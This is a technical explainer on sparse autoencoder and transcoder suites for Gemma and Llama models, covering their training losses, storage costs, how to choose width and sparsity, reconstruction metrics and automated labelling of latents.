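$$b_{enc}' = C\,b_{enc} - C\,W_{enc}\,b_{dec}, \qquad b_{dec}' = C\,b_{dec}, \qquad \theta' = C\,\theta$$

with the two weight matrices unchanged. The second term in the first formula is there because, during training, they subtracted the decoder bias from each activation before encoding it. He and colleagues also rescaled every decoder direction to length 1 and adjusted the encoder to compensate.

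In all three suites, a latent's activation is the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, in the model's own units. An activation of 30 may be large at an early layer and small at a late one, so comparisons across layers should account for the typical length of each layer's activation vectors.

Gemma 2 normalises the MLP's input and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Lieberum and colleagues moved these gains into the MLP's weights before training the Gemma Scope transcoders, so the transcoders should be given input without the gains applied. Their paper includes code for loading the model with its weights changed in this way.

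### What Gemma Scope 2 changed

McDougall and colleagues kept JumpReLU and most of the earlier settings, but changed the loss. Their sparsity penalty aims at a chosen number of active latents, $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda \left(\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\right)\big(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

The penalty grows as the count moves above or below the target. The factor in front is meant to make the slope about the same as the old penalty's when the count is twice the target, but as printed, the slope there is four times as steep. This penalty let the team set the target sparsity directly, which is why Gemma Scope 2 has the same few L0 bands throughout.

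A second penalty discourages latents from being active too often. The original JumpReLU SAEs had a few latents that were active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that these made up fewer than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE with 131K, or about 80, and tended to be hard to interpret. In a research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute them to the L0 penalty, which depends only on the average frequency across latents. Two latents that are each active on 5% of tokens receive the same penalty as a pair active on 9.9% and 0.1%. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, which eliminated the very frequent latents with a small loss of accuracy.

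Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was an improvement. Some frequent latents may stand for something real but not yet understood, and the penalty may only split an obscure latent into several rarer, equally obscure ones. McDougall and colleagues used a modified version of the penalty and report that an aggressive setting can eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. Such a dictionary is unlikely to have a single latent for a property that most tokens share, such as being in English.

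### Matryoshka training

Gemma Scope 2 also uses Matryoshka training, which addresses a side effect of sparsity called feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", because a new latent represented that name. The sparsity penalty favors this because, if the Lily latent's direction also contains the "female" part, one active latent can replace two. But a researcher who relies on the general latent will then miss Lily, with no warning.

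The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE make absorption more costly. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first $m$ latents, for a series of sizes $m$:

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2$$

The main experiment of Bussmann and colleagues used separate reconstructions from the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Suppose the latent for female words is number 900 and the one for Lily is number 20,000. The three smallest reconstructions can use the first but not the second. If number 900 does not activate on "Lily", all three lack the "female" part, and the loss counts that error three times. The loss is therefore lower if the general latent stays active and the Lily latent adds only what is particular to the name.

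At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a Matryoshka SAE with about 40 latents active per token had an absorption rate of 0.05 on latents for a word's first letter, compared with 0.49 for a similar SAE without nesting. The Matryoshka SAE had slightly worse reconstruction and took about 50% longer to train. The reduction in absorption is large, but it was measured on one type of concept at one layer. McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting, where a general latent breaks up entirely into specific ones.

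As the nesting would suggest, low-numbered latents in the Gemma 3 1B SAEs are active much more often than high-numbered ones, though not in strict order. Someone looking for broad properties can start at the beginning of the list.

### Fine-tuning on predictions and on chat

Squared error, like FVU, does not measure whether a mistake affects the model's output. One alternative is to put the reconstruction back into the model during training and penalise the change in its next-token probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Doing this throughout training takes a lot of compute because every step requires running the language model. It also prevents shuffling the activations or sharing one set of them among several dictionaries. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) estimates that, for six SAEs at the middle layer of a model, this increases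 the compute needed to collect activations by up to 48 times.

Karvonen found that it is enough to do this for the last 25 million tokens, which cut delta loss by 20% to 50%. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned "a select few" of their dictionaries with a version of this method, minimising

$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

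where MSE is the squared reconstruction error. The factor $\alpha$ brings the two terms to the same size, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the predictions get. The benefits beyond lower loss are uncertain. In Karvonen's tests on ReLU SAEs, fine-tuning made single latents better at identifying concepts but made it harder to remove a misleading correlation from a classifier by deleting latents. Karvonen expects the method to be most useful for circuit analysis, where large reconstruction errors can hide important steps.

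The chat dictionaries went through a different kind of fine-tuning. Smith and colleagues suspected that the original chat SAEs for Gemma 2 9B had missed chat-specific features because the training data contained no replies from the model. They trained new SAEs on chats from scratch and also fine-tuned existing ones. Both did better than the originals at helping to detect harmful requests, with no systematic difference between them. Randomly resetting some latents before fine-tuning, to make room for new features, did not significantly improve detection and lowered the latents' interpretability scores. Smith and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning a base SAE on some chat data, as McDougall and colleagues later did.

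### Dictionaries that span layers

A cross-layer transcoder needs far more weights than a set of ordinary transcoders. Each latent has a separate output direction for every layer it writes to, so a latent at the first of $n$ layers has $n$ directions and a latent at the last has one. If every layer has the same number of latents, the decoder needs $n(n+1)/2$ blocks of weights, one for each pairing of a latent's layer with a layer it writes to. Gemma 3 270M, with 18 layers, needs 171 blocks, and the 1B model, with 26, needs 351. The 27B model, with 62 layers, would need 1,953, which is more than eleven times as many as the 270M model for about three and a half times the depth. By the same count, a crosscoder on four layers needs ten.

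The calculations can take less computation than the number of weights suggests, because few latents are active on any token. McDougall and colleagues describe code that processes only the active latents, so computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The weights still have to fit in memory, and the team split them across many chips. Their paper is inconsistent about how the multi-layer dictionaries achieve sparsity during training. In one passage they write that they typically used BatchTopK, a relative of TopK that fixes the number of active latents across a whole batch, and then converted the result to JumpReLU, but in another they describe BatchTopK as an experiment. The released dictionaries use JumpReLU in either case.

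To save time, McDougall and colleagues built the starting weights from finished single-layer dictionaries. Matryoshka training made it easy to pick important latents, since these tend to come first. But taking the first few thousand from each layer gave many near-copies of the same latent. So they worked upwards from the earliest layer, and each time they chose a latent, they ruled out the most similar latents in later layers. They measured similarity by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction with the later one's encoder direction.

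The combined dictionary started with far too many active latents, so McDougall and colleagues lowered the target L0 over 50,000 steps. In the crosscoder they examined, the decoder directions at the end of training were still fairly similar to those at the start. They take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations to what a multi-layer dictionary needs. It could also mean that training stays near its starting point, in which case the crosscoders may have inherited gaps from the single-layer SAEs.

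### Storage and computing

Storage was a large part of the cost for Google. One activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers of 4 bytes each, so 8 billion of them take up

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

or about 104 tebibytes (TiB), which agrees with the figure of about 100 TiB per site and layer that Lieberum and colleagues give. The model has 126 combinations of site and layer, which makes 12.8 pebibytes (PiB). Gemma 2 2B has shorter vectors, of 2,304 numbers, and adds 5.1 PiB. The sum is slightly above their own estimate of 17 PiB for the two models. With the longer runs, the 27B model and some spare data, they stored about 20 PiB in all.

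Training the SAEs took more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an SAE with 131K latents processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, so training it on 8 billion tokens would take about a day. At that speed, one SAE needs about 1.3 gigabytes of activations per second, and the release has more than 2,000 SAEs. To reduce the load on the disks, SAEs at the same site shared data servers, so they did not all train on exactly the same data in the same order.

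McDougall and colleagues report that Gemma Scope 2 used about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as Gemma Scope, and has more than 1 trillion trained parameters. Gemma Scope had hundreds of billions.

Zhengfu He and colleagues avoided most of the storage by generating activations as needed and discarding them after use. They report that a single Nvidia A100 GPU is then enough to train SAEs on a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. But the language model must process the text again for each new dictionary at the same position. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. They add that generating them on the fly makes more sense for a team that has little disk space or has already chosen its training settings. That approach suits Llama Scope, which has two widths and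 a single L0, much better than Gemma Scope, which has many levels of sparsity.

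## Setting width and sparsity

Gemma Scope has residual-stream SAEs in seven widths for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with several L0 values at each width. To choose an SAE, researchers usually start with a plot called a sparsity-fidelity curve.

### Reading a sparsity-fidelity curve

The plot shows L0 on the horizontal axis and delta loss or FVU on the vertical axis. Each point is one dictionary, and a line joins dictionaries of the same width. Each line falls from left to right because extra active latents reduce the error. The best dictionaries by this standard are towards the bottom left, with few active latents and low error.

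Suppose that three dictionaries have L0 values of 20, 60 and 180, and delta losses of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.07. The second uses 40 more active latents per token than the first and halves the delta loss. The third uses another 120 and lowers the loss by only 0.03. Unless the task needs very accurate reconstructions, the second is a sensible choice. Extra active latents also make the results harder to interpret. Lieberum and colleagues estimated how much each active latent contributes to the model's score for the correct next token. As L0 rose, the influence spread over more latents, especially in the residual stream.

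One can compare two widths or training methods by reading their curves at the same height or the same L0. For example, He and colleagues found that their TopK SAEs needed only about 50 active latents to match or beat ordinary ReLU SAEs with about 150.

The curve can rule out a poor dictionary, but a dictionary that does well on it may still not be useful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of an infinitely wide dictionary with a separate latent for every activation vector. It could reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1, but nobody would learn anything from it.

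### What a rise in loss means

Delta loss is easier to judge as a change in perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Take the rise of 0.162 that Llama Scope's wider residual-stream SAE at layer 15 causes in the base model. Since

$$e^{0.162} \approx 1.18,$$

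perplexity goes up by 18%, for example from 8 to about 9.4. The rise of 0.090 in the chat model multiplies perplexity by only 1.09.

The chat model's loss may rise less simply because the model gives its top next token a higher probability, so the smaller rise does not show a better fit. When one token has most of the probability, a moderate error barely changes the loss, but the same error can raise it much more when two tokens are nearly tied.

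When Lieberum and colleagues put base-model SAEs into the Gemma 2 9B chat model, the loss on users' prompts sometimes fell, even though the SAEs reconstructed the activations imperfectly. They attribute this to chat training, which teaches a model to write replies but doesn't reward it for staying good at predicting what users write. A researcher who wants to know how well a dictionary fits a new model should therefore measure FVU as well as loss.

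Small rises in loss can also be more serious than they look, because large models improve only a little with each increase in training compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, which raised its loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Some papers instead report "loss recovered", which compares the reconstruction with setting the whole activation to zero:

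$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{orig}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace them. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0 and a residual-stream SAE raises it to 2.1. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so $H_0$ might be 12, and the SAE recovers 99% of the loss. Zeroing one MLP output might raise the loss only to 2.2. An SAE there that also raised the loss to 2.1 would recover just 50%, even though the delta loss is 0.1 in both cases.

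### Comparing sites

An FVU that does little harm in an MLP output can be harmful in the residual stream, because the stream's vectors vary much more. If the stream's vectors have a variance of 10,000 and an MLP's outputs have a variance of 100, an FVU of 0.1 at both sites gives later layers a squared error of 1,000 from the stream and 10 from the MLP output.

McDougall and colleagues found that in Gemma 3, as in Gemma 2, FVU was similar at all sites but delta loss was higher in the residual stream. By contrast, Llama Scope reports that its residual-stream SAEs generally did better than those at other sites on sparsity, explained variance and delta loss. The paper suggests that a single sublayer often contributes only a small part of a feature, which makes its output noisy to learn from. Its way of calculating explained variance may favour the residual stream, but this cannot account for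 the difference in delta loss. The ranking of sites therefore seems to depend on the model or the training method, so it is worth checking for the suite being used.

### Why variance figures from different suites do not compare

Gemma Scope's FVU divides the squared error by the error of always guessing the mean activation. Llama Scope's explained variance uses a different denominator, the raw squared length of the activation:

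$$EV = 1 - \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2}$$

The average squared length of a set of vectors equals the squared length of their mean plus their variance around it. Suppose the squared length of the mean is 90, the variance is 10, and a reconstruction has an average squared error of 2. Gemma Scope's method divides the error by the variance, so the FVU is 2/10 and the dictionary explains 80% of the variance. Llama Scope's method divides the error by the average squared length, 100, which gives 98%. A dictionary that learned only the mean would score 0% by Gemma Scope's method and 90% by Llama Scope's. Comparing the published figures directly would therefore make Llama Scope look better than it is, by an amount that depends on the size of the mean.

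Subtracting the mean does not remove every distortion. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the vector at a few tokens, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction can account for most of the variance in a middle layer as a result. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, which hides its errors on everything else. If the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then approximately

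$$\frac{FVU_{rest}}{FVU_{total}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

where $FVU_{rest}$ covers all the other directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The distortion is milder in Gemma Scope 2, where FVU outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the total. A reported FVU of 0.10 would correspond to about 0.21 for the part of the activation that most researchers care about. Llama Scope probably avoids the worst distortion because He and colleagues excluded the token that begins each text from training. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

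As a remedy, Delisle and Tan suggest that people who train their own dictionaries remove the dominant direction from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. At the same L0, this reduced the error on the remaining variance by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

### What more width buys

At a fixed L0, wider dictionaries reconstruct better in all three suites. Some of the additional latents come from feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace one general latent. Others may represent common combinations of features. If French text and legal text often occur together, a latent for "French legal text" lets the dictionary use one active latent instead of two, although the model may represent the two properties separately. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that the sparsity penalty encourages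 wide dictionaries to learn such combinations at the expense of new features.

He et al. offer a counterexample from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. They started from a latent in the narrower SAE that is active on events harmful to humanity, and collected the latents with the most similar directions in both the narrower and wider SAEs. The wider SAE had a latent that was active only on Brexit. The closest match in the narrower SAE was a general latent for historical movements. They conclude that wider SAEs can learn entirely new features.

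Splitting could also explain this example, if a latent for historical movements divides into latents for particular movements, including Brexit. Ruling that out would require showing that the narrower SAE loses information about Brexit that the wider one keeps. New latents and split latents probably both occur, but one example isn't enough to estimate their proportions.

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, mostly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and tested them in eight ways. As width grew from 4K to 16K and 65K latents, reconstruction improved and individual latents became easier for a language model to describe, but feature absorption, the problem that Matryoshka training targets, got worse.

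Most types of SAE also became worse at removing an unwanted concept as they got wider. The test uses a classifier that should identify people's professions from short biographies but has also learned to rely on gender. The researchers delete a few latents related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions. Wider SAEs did worse even when the researchers varied the number of deleted latents, which suggests that the concept had spread over many latents. The exception was Matryoshka SAEs, which generally improved on this test with width and showed only a slight rise in absorption.

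The widest SAEs in these experiments may have been undertrained, since every width had the same 500 million training tokens, far fewer than in Gemma Scope. Still, the results are a reason to choose width differently in different suites. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which do not use Matryoshka training, a narrow dictionary is the safer place to look for a broad property such as "medical text", while a wide one is better for something specific, such as a single political event. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, so starting with 262K latents should be less of a disadvantage there.

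### How many latents should be active

Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs with L0 values from 20 to 1,000 and found that the best value depends on the task.

| Task | L0 that tends to work best |
|---|---|
| Describing latents in words | low |
| Finding one latent that detects a known concept | moderate |
| Removing an unwanted concept from a classifier | moderate |
| Avoiding feature absorption | high |
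| Reconstructing activations accurately | high |
| Changing one fact about an entity and leaving others alone | above 400 |
| Deleting one category without affecting others | above 400 |

The second-last task might, for example, involve making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. As a compromise across all the tests, the researchers suggest an L0 between 50 and 150. Their results also confirm that a sparsity-fidelity curve is a poor guide to usefulness. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than several other types at low L0, but came first on five of the eight measures in the usual L0 range.

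Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, make a stronger claim. They argue that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it too low corrupts every latent in the dictionary. The mechanism is easiest to see with two features, $A$ and $B$, that the model represents as perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose that $A$ is present 80% of the time when $B$ is, and that the SAE may use only one latent on such tokens. If the latent points exactly along $B$, it misses all of $A$, and the average squared error is

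$$0.8 \times 1^2 = 0.8.$$

If the latent instead adds $B + 0.8A$, the average error is

$$0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16.$$

Training will therefore favor the mixed latent, although it matches neither feature. When two features tend to exclude each other, the same pressure puts a negative amount of one into the latent for the other. In their example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

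They checked this on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features had 4.88, so a researcher relying on a sparsity-fidelity curve would have rejected the correct dictionary. Too high an L0 also produced latents that mixed features, but many latents remained correct, whereas too low an L0 affected them all. A higher L0 is therefore the safer choice when the right value is uncertain.

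Starting with too low an L0 also left lasting errors. When L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training, many latents were still wrong at the end, whereas an SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the right features. Llama Scope gradually lowered the number of active latents during training, so it at least approached its target from above, which is the safer direction.

With a real model nobody knows the true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. Latents that contain pieces of the same features should point in more similar directions. The test takes the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions $d_i$:

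$$c_{dec} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

On the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B, small sets of latents were best at detecting known concepts at the L0 this measure indicated. The test needs only the dictionary's weights, so a Gemma Scope user could compare versions of a dictionary with different L0s and prefer those with low similarity.

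Their conclusion that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0 is less certain than the mechanism, because the artificial features were perpendicular and fixed in number. A language model may have no single correct L0, especially if it represents some things in more complicated ways. But *SAEBench* independently found that SAEs separate concepts better at high L0, and both results are reasons to distrust very sparse dictionaries.

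The choice of L0 matters most for Gemma Scope 2, whose every-layer grid offers an L0 of about 10 or about 100. The sparser setting gives short, readable lists of active latents, but the denser one is better for most purposes. Llama Scope offers only an L0 of 50, which is at the lower end of the recommended range. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope's 262K-latent dictionary with an L0 of 121 is a reasonable default.

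One argument for keeping L0 near 50 is that a high interpretability score is then some evidence that steering will work. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models. They ranked the SAEs by how well a language model could describe the latents, and again by how well adding a latent's direction to the residual stream steered replies towards a concept. Agreement between the two rankings, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at about 160 and −0.22 at about 520. Each figure rests on only 15 SAEs, and only the first differs clearly from zero, so researchers using denser dictionaries have to test steering directly.

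### Latents that are rarely or almost always active

L0 and width together determine how often the average latent is active. In Llama Scope's narrower SAEs, with 50 active latents out of 32,768, the average latent is active on one token in 655. In the wider ones, it is active on about one in 2,600. Lieberum and colleagues found that most latents in Gemma 2 9B were also active less often as width increased.

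A dead latent is never active, so it wastes part of the dictionary. It is hard to distinguish from a latent that represents something rare. He et al. considered it satisfactory for about 10% of latents to be inactive over 100,000 tokens. However, a latent that is active on one token in 100,000 has more than a one-in-three chance of being inactive throughout a sample of that size. Before dismissing a latent as dead, a researcher should try a much larger sample or text on unusual subjects.

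He and colleagues also aimed to keep the share of latents active on more than a tenth of tokens below 2%. With an L0 of 50, the dictionaries always meet this target, because at most 500 latents can be active that often, which is only 1.5% of the narrower dictionary. A useful limit would have to be much stricter.

Researchers disagree about whether these very frequent, or dense, latents are a fault. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes dense latents in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that reappeared however the team trained the SAE. The two most frequent depended on position: one was more active later in the text and the other earlier. But dense latents often came in pairs with opposite directions, and the less frequent latent in each pair usually seemed meaningless. The team conjectured that training had failed to find a good solution, and that the less frequent latent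 was there to cancel errors made by the more frequent one.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for the pairs. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to describe a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. To test whether dense latents come from the training method, the researchers removed the directions of the dense latents from activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense signal seems to be in the model's activations.

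They also identified what some of the dense latents do across Gemma Scope:

- Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
- In the last layer, some promote tokens with a particular first letter. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.
- Others in the last layer regulate how certain the model is. Removing the direction of one such pair changed how widely the model spread its predictions, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the model's final normalisation fixed.
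- In the middle layers, some appear to follow whatever topic is current. Steering with them pushed the model towards topics from the same text, but the connection was usually unclear when a judge compared the output with examples from other texts.

The evidence is good for position and certainty, which the researchers could measure. It is weaker for the topic-following latents, which might represent a general property that nobody has recognised. The retraining experiment also does not show whether each dense latent is a sensible unit, since many pairs of latents could describe the same dense directions.

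Gemma Scope has no penalty on frequent latents, so it is better than Gemma Scope 2 for studying properties such as position or certainty. To find what is distinctive about a particular prompt, it makes sense to set dense latents aside first, because they are also active on many unrelated prompts.

### Where reconstructions get worse

Published averages don't show how reconstruction error varies with token position. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error was close to zero on the first few tokens and then rose quickly. It levelled off after about 100 tokens for attention outputs and more gradually for the residual stream. For MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. They suggest that attention does more as the text gets longer, while MLPs mostly handle local patterns such as common phrases. A test on very short prompts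 will therefore make a residual-stream dictionary look better than it is on ordinary documents.

In Llama Scope, He and colleagues measured extra error beyond the training length. This error seemed to be levelling off by the end of their long documents, but they had only 166 of them.

Gemma Scope's SAEs did worst on the multilingual Europarl collection and best on a set of formulaic mathematics problems, so some of the gap may come from how predictable the texts are, and not only from the mostly English training data. Anyone working in another language, or using a base dictionary on a chat model, should measure FVU on their own text before relying on a failed search.

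All these figures come from inserting one dictionary into the model at a time. The papers on the three suites do not report the effect of using dictionaries at many layers together, which replacing all the model's activations would require. If each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers added 0.162 to the loss and these increases added up, the loss would rise by 5.2 and perplexity nearly 180-fold. The real increase could be smaller, because a vector that one SAE has simplified may be easier for the next to reconstruct, or larger, because later SAEs would receive vectors unlike those in their training data.

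Lieberum and colleagues found that running the model and one SAE with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers made a negligible difference. The lower precision is therefore unlikely to be a problem, and it saves memory when someone loads several dictionaries.

Researchers can avoid most of the damage by keeping the reconstruction error. In several of their tests, Karvonen and colleagues calculate the difference between the real activation and its reconstruction, change the chosen latents, and add the difference back. If the latents are unchanged, the model behaves exactly as before. But the model then relies partly on this error, which the latents do not explain.

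## Labelling every latent automatically

A downloaded dictionary doesn't include labels for its latents. Latent 157 in one of Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B is an encoder direction, a decoder direction, a bias and a threshold. Learning what it responds to requires looking at text that activates it. 30 million latents are too many to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source pipeline for this, and Neuronpedia runs a version of it.

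### From activations to a label

The first step is to run the language model and the SAE over a large body of text and record where each latent is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. A latent that is never active on this text can't get a label. In the 131K SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents in an average layer were never active. This share fell to 5% with longer passages, and to 1% with text more like the SAEs' training data.

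Next, the pipeline picks 40 excerpts for each latent, each 32 tokens long and including at least one token on which the latent is active. A language model called the explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, receives the excerpts with the active tokens marked and their activation values listed underneath. It is prompted to write a short description of what the excerpts have in common. The excerpts are too short to show when a latent depends on something several paragraphs earlier, and Paulo and colleagues left such latents for future work.

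Beyond a certain point, using a better explainer or showing it more excerpts makes little difference. Labels from Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human scored about the same, and only the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse. Showing 60 excerpts instead of 40 did not help, and neither did asking the explainer to reason step by step.

### Strong and weak activations

Many pipelines show the explainer only the excerpts on which the latent is most active, which can make the label too narrow. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a latent's strongest activations all concerned buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A sample from the whole range of activations also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. The label based on the wider sample had a fuzzing score (explained below) of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the narrower label. Guessing would score 0.5.

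Sampling the whole range can also make a label too vague, because weak activations often have little to do with the main pattern. Another latent's strongest activations were on text about food, often leftovers, and a label for that pattern scored 0.89. With a wider sample, the explainer produced a label about words that come before or after prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57.

Labels from the wider sample had a slightly higher median fuzzing score, 0.76 against 0.73 for labels from the strongest excerpts. But the test drew equally on weak and strong activations, which favours labels based on both. Labels from the strongest excerpts were better for ruling out text where the latent was inactive, so they may suit a researcher who plans to ignore weak activations. Scoring a label takes much more compute than writing one, but for important latents it could be worth writing both kinds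 and keeping the one that scores higher.

### Turning a label into a test

A good label should let a second language model, the scorer, work out something about the latent, and all the scores below measure whether it does.

| Score | What the scorer does with the label | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts the latent's activation on every token | 0.60 |
| Detection | decides whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage | 0.59 |
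| Fuzzing | decides whether the marked tokens fit the label | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | predicts the passage's text, with and without the label | 0.34 |
| Embedding | measures how similar the label and the passage are | 0.32 |
| Intervention | judges how well the label fits text written while the latent is boosted | not measured |

The correlations come from 81 labels that people rated against at least five passages each.

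OpenAI researchers introduced simulation, the oldest of these methods, in 2023 for labelling neurons. The scorer uses the label to predict the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Predicting every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually test only a few passages, many of them chosen because the latent is strongly active there.

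Detection and fuzzing instead use yes-or-no questions, on equal numbers of passages where the latent is active and passages where it is inactive. The score is the share of correct answers. Paulo and colleagues argue that this captures most of what matters, because a latent is inactive on nearly all text and the main thing to predict is whether it is active at all.

Surprisal scoring uses a model's ability to predict text. For a passage $x$ and label $z$, it calculates

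$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is a stock label, "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should make the passage easier to predict when the latent is active on it, and should help less when it is not. Embedding scoring turns the label and each passage into vectors and compares them. For both methods, the final score is the chance that a random active passage ranks above a random inactive one.

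The same label can get a high fuzzing score and a low detection score. One latent at layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B is active on phrases such as "is needed", and its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label's fuzzing score was 0.90, because the scorer could recognise the right verbs once they were marked. Its detection score was 0.43, worse than guessing, because nearly every passage contains such a verb. This combination of scores therefore suggests that the label describes the right words but omits the context in which the latent responds to them.

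Neither score is good at catching a label that is too broad. In a July 2024 post on an earlier version of the pipeline, EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it will still score well because random passages on which the latent is inactive will rarely contain "stop". A harder test would use passages that activate latents with similar directions. EleutherAI also asked a model to write new sentences to fit each label, and for many labels the sentences did not activate the latent.

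### A latent that is easier to describe by its output

Latent 157 of the 131K residual-stream SAE at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B tends to be active where the next words are likely to concern reputation. These contexts may have little in common on the surface, and could include a sentence about a company after a scandal and one about what a restaurant is known for. To describe them accurately, the explainer would have to work out what Gemma is about to output, which Gemma's first 32 layers have already partly computed. The latent's ordinary label had a detection score of only 0.6.

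Its effect is much simpler. When Paulo and colleagues raised its activation, the model produced words associated with reputation. They built a second version of the pipeline for such latents:

1. Take 10 prompts and cut each one off at the first token where the latent is active.
2. Raise the latent's activation and record which next tokens gain the most probability.
3. Have an explainer summarise those tokens in a short label.

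To score the label, the model continues 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, with and without the boost. A scorer then estimates how probable the label $z$ is as a description of each continuation:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{boosted text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

For example, if the boosted text raises the probability of the label "reputation" from 1% to 5%, the difference in log probability is $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. A strong enough boost would make almost any latent easy to label, because the model would repeat a few words. Scores are therefore comparable only between boosts that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount.

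At layer 32, these labels scored higher than both labels shuffled between latents and labels for an untrained SAE. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, and many that had seemed impossible to label turned out to have a recognisable effect. The method works best in later layers, which are closer to the output.

EleutherAI tried a way to include a latent's effect that takes less compute because it requires no generated text. Multiplying the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens gives the tokens that the latent promotes directly. In a small Pythia model, one latent was active on a mixture of function words and punctuation, and the explainer at first found no pattern. When given the promoted tokens, which included "her", "she" and "herself", the explainer revised its label to mention female pronouns.

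### How well the labels score

Paulo and colleagues tested labels for Gemma Scope SAEs and for SAEs they trained on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows median scores.

| What the labels describe | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, residual-stream SAE, 131K | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, residual-stream SAE, 16K | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
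| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE, 262K | 0.81 | 0.83 |
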